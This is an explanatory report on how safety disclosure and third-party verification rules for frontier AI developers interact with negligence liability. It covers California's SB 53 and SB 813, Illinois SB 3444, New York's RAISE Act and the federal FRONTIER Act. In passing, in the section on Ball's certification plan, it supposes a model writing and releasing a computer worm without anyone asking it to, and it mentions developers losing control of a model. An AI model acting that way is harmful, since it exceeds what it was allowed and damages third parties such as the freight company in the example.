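# Disclosure and Third-Party Verification for Frontier AI: Effects on Developer Liability and Competition over Safety

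## The claim and the legal terms it rests on

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators and researchers have made various proposals for these companies to publish safety information about their models in a standard form and for outside bodies to check it. The usual argument for these proposals is that governments and the public would learn more about the risks. Another is that a developer that takes care, and can prove it, should face fewer and weaker lawsuits, and its rivals should come under pressure to take as much care.

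*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contains a prominent statement of this further reason. The report came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models, in September 2024, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech recounts. Published in June 2025, it says that ample public information about safety practices "would protect developers from safety-related litigation" if independent parties had verified it, and that companies with doubtful practices would be the most exposed. Elsewhere it makes the weaker claim of "potentially reducing" liability. It also cites the saving in legal costs as a partial response to the complaint that disclosure rules slow innovation.

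### The argument from tobacco and the Morris worm

The main historical support comes from the cigarette industry. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The manufacturers found the same link in their own research, yet they paid for public statements and studies that stressed doubt. They lobbied against strong warnings, and from 1966 they had to print only a single line of warning on each packet. States and people with smoking-related illnesses sued, and the litigation made the internal research public. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments due over the first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion. They conclude that when a new product injures people and outsiders cannot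 see how its maker handled the risk, lawsuits will predictably follow.

The history of tobacco shows that concealment can end in enormous liability, but it is much weaker evidence that candour prevents it. A manufacturer that had published everything in 1954 would still have been selling a product that killed its customers. No manufacturer did so, which leaves no honest company whose liability we could compare with the others'. The authors say they do not mean to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. Some commenters on their draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and frameworks voluntarily.

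In the other case, no regulator was in place. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a self-copying program meant to count the machines on the internet. It compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day, and Morris could not stop it. Researchers had long known about the weaknesses it exploited. The government responded by prosecuting Morris, but the weaknesses remained. He became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and received probation, a fine and community service. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that when legislators have set no rules, courts become the regulator by default and regulate piecemeal.

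This was a criminal case against the worm's author, not the makers of the vulnerable software. It therefore supports the point about courts filling a gap, but has little to do with whether disclosure protects a company from civil suits.

Litigation is called "reactive" because it begins after someone has suffered harm. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that several years, sometimes decades, can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. Most viable claims settle before then, which leaves few precedents from which other companies can learn what the law requires. The prospect of a suit can still change behaviour in advance, and companies will pay to avoid long proceedings.

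### Disclosure, verification and the race to the top

A disclosure regime is a set of rules on what safety information a developer must publish or report, in what form and to whom. California has one in SB 53, a 2025 statute that covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, models above a threshold of computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), every frontier developer must post a report on its website giving a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part.

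Verification means that a body outside the company checks such statements. SB 53 does not require it. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A reader of a developer's report may therefore learn that no outsider checked it.

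Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure without verification is not enough. They again cite the tobacco industry to show that a company can distort the evidence even when the facts are available. They make a similar argument about the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. They define a third party as someone with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer, which excludes paid contractors. Such outsiders are numerous, have varied backgrounds, and have less reason to please the company.

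The authors then argue that disclosure changes how companies compete. Once safety measures are public and verified, a company that departs from good practice does so publicly and invites scrutiny, so it has a stronger incentive to keep up. They call this a "race to the top", in which rivals match or exceed one another's safety, as opposed to a "race to the bottom", in which each cuts safety to get ahead. They cite no study or historical case for this step, and they don't specify who would scrutinise companies or what consequences a company would face for ignoring the scrutiny. They do address what scholars call "transparency washing", where companies publish a great deal and change nothing. They reply that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and governments act on what they find, which assumes that somebody will act.

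### How a negligence suit proceeds

Tort law, which is mostly made by judges, lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully harms them. Its most general claim is negligence, in which the plaintiff alleges that the defendant harmed them by taking less care than the law requires. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is also the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

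Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case in which a company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Suppose a freight company loses its booking system to the worm and sues the developer.

Lawyers usually divide the claim into duty, breach, causation and damages. The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, but a court may refuse to extend it to harm that the defendant could not have foreseen or that came about through a third party's crime. The developer's own publications can therefore affect whether the court finds a duty. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies openly acknowledge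 the danger of serious misuse, and that this will help plaintiffs show it was foreseeable. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) may add to the effect because it defines a catastrophic risk as, among other things, a "foreseeable and material" one. A developer that publishes its assessment of such a risk will have trouble arguing later that the risk was unforeseeable.

If the judge lets the case go on, the jury decides the remaining questions. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard jury instruction, the freight company must prove that the developer was negligent, that the freight company suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. Jurors judge the developer's conduct against the standard of care. Under the council's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), they must decide "how a reasonably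 careful person would have acted" in the defendant's place.

Industry practice is good evidence of what a careful company does, but a company can follow it and still be liable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 decision that held the operators of a tugboat liable for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs at the time had none either, but the court reasoned that a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for want of one. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry some legal force. They also claim, much as the California authors do, that thorough documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers.

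Commentators disagree about how much proof of standard testing would protect a developer from liability. An essay in Noema predicts that a developer that does all the usual evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) is unlikely to be liable when a criminal gets round its safeguards, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. Ramakrishnan thinks courts will be less forgiving. On this view, releasing a model with a large remaining risk can itself be careless, however diligently the company tested it. The disagreement matters for disclosure because a certificate that a developer ran the standard tests would give it much more protection if the Noema prediction is right.

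A claim can fail for lack of causation even where the developer was plainly careless. The freight company must show that the missing precaution would have prevented its loss, for instance that proper testing would have led the developer to delay the release or add a safeguard that would have stopped the criminal. If the claim succeeds, damages compensate the company for the loss. A jury may add punitive damages if the developer knew of the danger and disregarded it.

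Discovery takes place between the complaint and the trial, and lets each side compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Plaintiffs use it to look for evidence such as an email in which an engineer asked for more time. Ramakrishnan describes how both sides use such records in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. The company replied that its model had passed thorough testing and pointed to its published safety scorecard. This is the kind of defense the California authors' theory describes, but OpenAI's use of it doesn't indicate that a court will accept it.

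The most serious objection to the claim also arises from discovery. A company that investigates its product's dangers can offer the investigation as proof of care. But the same records may help a plaintiff prove causation, and they show that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that the threat of liability can discourage developers from testing for risks and disclosing what they find. If so, a developer's lawyers may advise it to disclose only what the rules require.

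### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply one form of it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify, but judges are reluctant to add activities to this category. Developers could also face products liability, which mixes strict and negligence-like rules for defective goods, but most states have not settled whether an AI model is a "product."

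The case for verified disclosure is much weaker under strict liability, because evidence of care would not defeat the freight company's claim. That evidence might still reduce punitive damages, and careful companies should have fewer accidents.

The difference is largest for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with assets of $5 billion might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of disaster, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Because the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, its expected costs under strict liability, including safety spending, are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million respectively, so it will choose the basic regime. Society's expected costs run in the opposite order, from about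 $2 billion under the basic regime down to $400 million under the comprehensive one.

Now suppose the rule is negligence and the court accepts the advanced regime as reasonable care. The developer would pay $50 million for the regime and owe no damages, so the advanced regime would be its best choice. The comprehensive regime would still cost $200 million, far more than the $60 million the developer expects to lose by being careless. Negligence rewards extra care, as Ramakrishnan argues, but on these numbers only up to the advanced regime. It does so only if the developer can count on a court to recognise the care it took, which verification is supposed to make possible.

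### Three kinds of liability shield

In ordinary negligence law, proof that a company complied with the applicable rules is evidence in its favour, but it is not conclusive. A liability shield goes further by reducing a developer's liability if the developer meets set conditions. Bommasani and colleagues do not propose one, though some bills do. In the freight company's suit, for example, the condition might be that an approved verifier has certified the developer's safety practices.

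If the certificate grants immunity, the judge dismisses the suit at the outset, and the freight company probably never sees the developer's internal documents. Broadly similar liability waivers exist for other technologies; Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* gives COVID vaccines and SpaceX rocket launches as examples.

An affirmative defence leaves more to argue about. According to FindLaw's legal dictionary, it defeats a claim without denying the plaintiff's allegations, and the defendant bears the burden of proving it. The developer would have to prove that it held a valid certificate and met its conditions, and the freight company could demand documents to contest that. If the developer succeeded, it would win even if the jurors thought a careful company would have held the model back.

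With a rebuttable presumption, the jury starts from the assumption that the developer took reasonable care, and the freight company may try to disprove it. An email showing that the developer hid a failed test from the verifier might be enough. A negligence plaintiff has to prove carelessness anyway, so it is not obvious how much the presumption helps the developer. That depends on how strong the contrary evidence must be. A presumption can also work against the developer. Kierans and colleagues describe an example from the European Union's AI Liability Directive, a proposal abandoned in 2025. Courts would have presumed that providers of high-risk systems breached their duty if they defied an order to disclose evidence.

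Legislators can also cap the amount a company owes without changing the rules for deciding fault. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this for American nuclear operators, and Kierans and colleagues propose offering AI developers a cap in exchange for certification.

### The safe harbor for outside researchers

The phrase "safe harbor" causes confusion because people use it both for legal shields for developers and for protection for independent researchers who test their models. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid the probing that safety research requires, so an independent researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban from the platform or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor for such work, like the one security researchers have when they test other people's software. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea and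 distinguish it in a footnote from proposals to protect developers.

The researcher's safe harbor protects the person testing a model from the company that made it, while a developer's shield protects the company from liability to people its model has harmed. A legislature could adopt either without the other. The safe harbor takes nothing away from victims and may help them in court by making false safety claims easier to expose.

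### The claim in testable steps

The promise of fewer lawsuits depends on honest disclosure, accurate checking and courts that give credit for both. The promise of a race to the top needs the honesty and the accuracy too, but it can also work through customers and investors, so it might hold even if judges paid no attention to certificates. Taken apart, the whole claim requires that:

1. **Disclosures are truthful.** What developers publish has to match what they do, including the parts that would look bad in front of a jury.
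2. **Verifiers are accurate.** They need enough access and skill to tell careful developers from careless ones, and enough independence to report the difference. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading outside testers of frontier models currently depend on the developers' goodwill for access.
3. **Courts reward verified care.** Judges and juries, or a statute that binds them, must treat a developer with good verified practices better than one without, by more than the published record helps plaintiffs.
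4. **Buyers, investors and insurers reward it too.** They have to notice the difference and respond with custom, capital or lower premiums.
5. **Rivals respond by raising safety.** A competitor that sees a verified lead in safety must find it worthwhile to catch up. It could instead spend the money on more capable models, or do only what the verifier measures.

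## Bills and laws that offer legal protection in return for disclosure or certification

A legislature can require judges and juries to give a developer credit for verified care, which they might not otherwise do. Since 2025, legislators in Congress, Illinois and California have introduced bills that would reduce AI developers' liability if they published safety information or obtained a certificate. The bills differed considerably in which lawsuits they would block and how much they required of developers in exchange. None of these liability protections has become law. Governor Newsom signed the California bill in September 2026, but only after legislators had removed its protection.

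### Regulatory markets and private governance

Private oversight of AI companies was proposed before anyone suggested rewarding companies for accepting it. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would decide what results it wanted, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. Because companies would have to take part, the plan did not need to offer them anything in return.

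*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could voluntarily apply for certification from competing private bodies authorised by the government. The chosen body would check that the developer met "a heightened standard of care". To encourage participation, certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models.

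This protection applies only when a customer misuses the model. In the freight company's case from the previous section, a criminal used the model to write the worm, so a certified developer would escape liability. If the model had written and released the worm without anyone asking it to, the freight company could still sue. Suits under civil rights and consumer protection law would also still be allowed. Ball leaves out self-driving cars and robots, on the tentative view that existing law can handle them.

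Ball prefers private bodies to a government regulator mainly because AI changes so fast. Many legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but got much of their ability from extra training after the main run. A private body could instead certify the whole company, including its internal practices and the models it uses only in-house. It could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. Several bodies would operate at once, so they would compete on their methods.

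The best argument for the bargain is that it could lead developers to take more care than negligence law requires. Legislators have found it hard to regulate these companies through mandates, as when SB 1047 was vetoed and the audit requirement was dropped from SB 53. Under Ball's plan, some victims would lose their claims against the developer, but there should be fewer victims, provided the certifier's standard is higher than a court's. Companies that expect to fail certification could also stay out, which would leave the least careful developers subject only to ordinary law.

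### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It covered AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use to serve their clients. A developer would be immune from civil suits over a tool's errors that harmed clients, provided the developer had published a model card and a model specification. A model card summarises a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and a model specification sets out the instructions that shape the model's behaviour.

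The developer also had to tell professionals about the tool's known failures and keep all this information up to date. It could withhold trade secrets from the specification if they had no bearing on safety. It would lose the immunity if it engaged in reckless or wilful misconduct.

The bill's rationale is that a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses is better placed than its developer to catch a mistake about a particular patient. The patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice. This division of responsibility is plausible for a misread scan, but it doesn't apply to harm like the worm, where no professional stands between the model and the victim. The bill also did not require anyone outside the company to check what the company published. Congress has not passed it.

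### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill offering much broader protection from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, applied to companies that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. They would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

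A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol covering its tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. As worded, the bill required the developer to follow the protocol only up to the model's release. At release it had to publish a report summarising the test results and what it had done about the risks. It could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents. The protocol had to state whether outsiders would assess the model, but the bill did not require outside assessment. The bill set no minimum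 level of safety, and experts told Fortune (2026) that its bar was "very low".

Developers could also avoid the publishing requirements in several ways. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. If it had a similar protocol, it could qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements under the European Union's AI Act or by letting a US federal agency test its models. It could also qualify by complying with a similar framework in another state. If a court had accepted California's SB 53 as similar, large developers would have gained immunity in Illinois by complying with a law they already had to follow in California.

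The size threshold leads to strange results. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer released a model that helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon. The victims could sue for negligence if the attack injured 90 people and did little other damage, but not if it injured 110. The freight company would have kept its claim, because the worm did only millions of dollars of damage and a human criminal was behind it. Ball's plan would leave a developer liable when it loses control of a model, whereas SB 3444 would have protected the developer even then if the harm met the size threshold.

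OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". Fortune reported that Anthropic opposed the bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

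OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for support.

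That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which required the protocol and the report only as conditions for immunity. Removing the immunity would have left almost nothing to support apart from a ban on false statements in certificates about federal agreements. Still, OpenAI backed up its new position to some extent when it and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, a rival bill with mandatory third-party audits.

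The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported the rival bill, polled people in Illinois about exempting AI companies from liability. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED that 90% were opposed (reprinted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill*, 2026), but he gave neither the sample size nor the exact wording. As he described it, the poll asked about exemption in general, without mentioning any conditions a company would have to meet. The result suggests that a politician would struggle to defend an outright exemption, but it is weak evidence of what voters would think of a narrow shield for developers that had passed a demanding inspection.

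SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI products. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Legislators rewrote the bill repeatedly over the next 18 months. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the versions, which differ in who does the checking and what legal effect the result has in court.

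| Version | Who certifies or audits | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A "multistakeholder regulatory organization" (MRO), a private body designated by the Attorney General | Affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amended after the April 2025 hearing | The same | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | An independent verification organization (IVO), designated by a new state commission | None |
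| June 2026 | Auditors and IVOs, using standards from the commission | No liability solely for missing a standard |
| Signed September 2026 | IVOs, designated by an existing state agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive; no liability solely for missing a standard |

The March 2025 version offered by far the most protection. It was open to the developer of any AI model or application used in California, not only frontier developers. An MRO would certify that the developer exercised "heightened care" and followed best practice, and the developer would have to report the risks and incidents it found to the MRO. If the product was certified on the day of an injury, the developer would have a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage.

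Accounts of this version use different names for the legal protection, sometimes within one document. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls it "civil immunity" in its summary and an affirmative defence in its description of the text. "Affirmative defence" is correct, but the practical effect was close to immunity, because a defendant who proved that the certificate existed was protected even if it had been grossly careless.

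The committee also read the defence as covering everyone who used a certified product. It imagined a company that put certified self-driving software in its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

Supporters pointed to the speed of AI development. In a letter to the committee, a group of academics and civil society experts argued that traditional agencies could not keep up, while independent experts could write strong standards and still answer to government. They expected "legal and regulatory clarity" to help AI spread. The argument about clarity has some merit. With so few precedents, a developer about to release a model cannot know how much care a jury will later think was enough, but with a certificate it would know in advance.

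The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents trial lawyers who bring injury suits, answered that courts already take compliance into account. A developer that met sound certification standards could use that to argue that it had taken due care. If the standards were inadequate, the group argued, the bill would strip injured people of their rights without justification. On this argument, the defence would matter most when the certifier had got it wrong. The supporters' point about knowing in advance still holds, but that benefit has to outweigh the harm to injured people in those cases.

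Business groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no clear meaning, and that the Attorney General's office was the wrong place for technical judgements. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies. Both objected that industry would have too little say in the MROs. A coalition of technology-policy and children's groups opposed the bill because they thought the state should simply require AI companies to submit to regulation. The committee doubted that certified companies would keep looking for new dangers, and it feared that certifiers would lower their standards to win customers.

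### The rebuttable presumption

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, and the Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10 to 0. The presumption applied only to the developer, so the self-driving car company in the committee's example would have lost its protection.

The presumption was also very easy to overcome. A plaintiff had to introduce "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption", and the agreed wording did not require that evidence to be especially strong. In the freight company's suit, an internal email about rushed tests would probably have been enough. The presumption would therefore mostly have defeated plaintiffs who had no evidence and would have lost anyway.

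The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that the presumption could encourage people to bring claims they otherwise would not have, and could make proceedings more complex, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A court day costs the state about $10,500 in staff time, and the committee thought the total might reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. It did not explain why a rule that favours defendants would attract plaintiffs. Longer proceedings are more plausible, because the two sides could argue about whether the certificate was valid as well as whether the developer was careless.

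The version of the bill that the Senate voted on in January 2026 had also dropped the presumption. It set up a state commission to designate IVOs, which would certify products much as the MROs would have. Fathom still described the scheme as a convergence of "legal risk mitigation, regulatory innovation, and business incentive alignment". TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it contained a shield, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

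TechNet's argument was reasonable, because a voluntary inspection costs money and the state no longer offered anything in return. The Judiciary Committee had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government purchasers might be enough of a reward. If so, the bill could still encourage developers to compete over safety, even though it no longer promised them protection in court.

The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7. In June McNerney added two tiers of state standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Ordinary auditors would check whether a product met the legal minimum, and IVOs, which the committee called "super-auditors", would check whether it went well beyond that. This would have let a careful company distinguish itself from one that merely obeyed the law, which a race to the top requires.

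Amendments on 24 August also ended the two-tier system by removing both the commission and the state standards, and stated explicitly that no company had to hire an IVO. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed those changes in a letter that also warned of problems with third-party audits in general.

### The signed law and Connecticut's pilot

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can apply to become IVOs and the grounds for losing that designation. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

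One sentence on lawsuits remains in the new law. When someone alleges that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is close to ordinary negligence law and to what the trial lawyers asked for in 2025. The sentence should make it harder for a plaintiff to keep an audit out of the trial, but it does not specify how much weight jurors should give the audit.

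Even that small benefit is limited, because the sentence covers the fact that someone performed an audit but not whether the system passed. The benefit also depends on standards "identified" under the law, and since the August amendments the state no longer has to write its own. The agency is supposed to consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify suitable ones, so a developer cannot yet know which audits will count.

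Legislators also changed what an audit examines. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The signed version defines it as a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A jury in the freight company's case might therefore learn that the developer had proper procedures, but not whether the model was safe to release.

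The law also does not make a company liable solely for failing to meet a standard. A developer that tries an audit and does badly would not lose the case for that reason alone, although the freight company's lawyers could still try to use the results as evidence of carelessness.

Connecticut may have working IVOs sooner. Its General Assembly passed HB 5222 in spring 2026, which Transformer describes as a voluntary pilot programme for IVOs to assess AI systems. The pilot allows up to five IVOs. A pilot this small could show whether developers will volunteer for inspection and whether different verifiers reach similar conclusions about the same kind of system. It is unlikely to reveal much about lawsuits, since someone would first have to be harmed by a system that an IVO had assessed, and then sue.

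## Laws that require disclosure and audits without a liability shield

Legislators can also make disclosure compulsory and leave the ordinary law of negligence as it is. California, New York and Illinois have done this for frontier developers, and a bill in Congress would do it nationally. The European Union has its own disclosure duties, and its new product liability law makes withholding evidence riskier for companies. Governments enforce these duties with fines, so developers have a reason to comply even if no court gives them credit for complying. The duties also produce a record of what the developer promised and did, which either side can use in a lawsuit.

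### The template that three states share

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. In the framework, the company must state the level of capability at which it would treat a model as dangerous, what it would then do, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft.

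SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, but it requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and the state can fine the developer if it doesn't. Because the developer chooses what to promise, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. A regulator can easily tell whether a developer ran a named test before release, but will struggle to prove that its safeguards were not "appropriate".

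The statute also requires a transparency report for each new model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public may not know about. Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

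New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. It is stricter than California's law in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

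The rewriting removed the New York law's main rule about safety itself. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A jury could have used that rule as a standard of care, whereas the final law mostly requires developers to describe what they do. An earlier draft would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but legislators dropped that clause, much as California's legislators had done with SB 53.

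Illinois's SB 315 brings back the audit requirement. The sponsors of the federal bill discussed below describe it as "closely related" to the California and New York laws, and it requires the same combination of framework, transparency report and incident reports. From 1 January 2028, it also requires large developers to have an independent auditor check every year whether they have complied with their own frameworks. If the developer in the freight company's case had promised to test its model for hacking ability before release and then skipped the test, an Illinois auditor should notice. The auditor would have nothing to report if the developer had promised only a weak test and had run it.

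Audits like these need auditors whom outsiders can trust. California's register of auditors, created by AB 1405, lets a customer or a court find out who carried out an audit and gives the state a place to record complaints. The law does not require any developer to have an audit, and registration does not prove that an auditor is skilled at testing frontier models.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

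In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as ranging from workforce training to international standards. Its rules for frontier models covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and IVOs, and it would have restricted state laws for three years. In July, the two sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has no section on whistleblowers, and its limits on state law have no end date.

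The bill sorts developers into tiers by how much they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
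| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular reports on the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Because the federal bill counts spending as well as revenue, it could cover a company that spends billions on training but sells too little to reach SB 53's $500 million revenue line. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules, including minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to protect itself with vague promises. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is an odd choice, because training methods keep getting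 more efficient and a dangerous model may come to need less computing power.

### Two kinds of check

The annual compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. An outside auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any material departures from it and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted records, but may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

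An IVO would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The IVO must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot ask for changes before the government sees the report.

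A model can pass this test even if its developer leaves out a safeguard that is well worth its cost. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. The expected harm is $20 million, so the model passes easily. If a $1 million safeguard would halve the risk, it would prevent $10 million of expected harm, and a jury applying the reasoning of the tugboat case would probably find the developer careless for leaving it out. An IVO could still approve the model without it. A favourable assessment would therefore be weaker evidence of reasonable care than it sounds, unless the Under Secretary's rules or the IVO's own methods required more.

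After each report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the planned response is adequate. The developer must pass the opinion to the Under Secretary, and it can be fined up to $1 million a day if it doesn't take part in the process. The bill itself does not require the developer to adopt the recommendations, but the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

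These documents would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. If an IVO wrote that a model's protections against hacking were weak, and the developer declined to fix them, the correspondence would show that the developer knew of the danger and had a remedy available. The bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests but does not mention discovery, so a plaintiff could still demand them in a lawsuit. It also requires the developer and the IVO to keep unredacted copies for at least five years. A developer that accepted every recommendation would have an equally useful record for its defence.

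The bill gives immunity to the IVO, not the developer. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO that had assessed the model, but only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing its licence is meant to keep the IVO honest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give an IVO good reason to report weaknesses, perhaps including minor ones.

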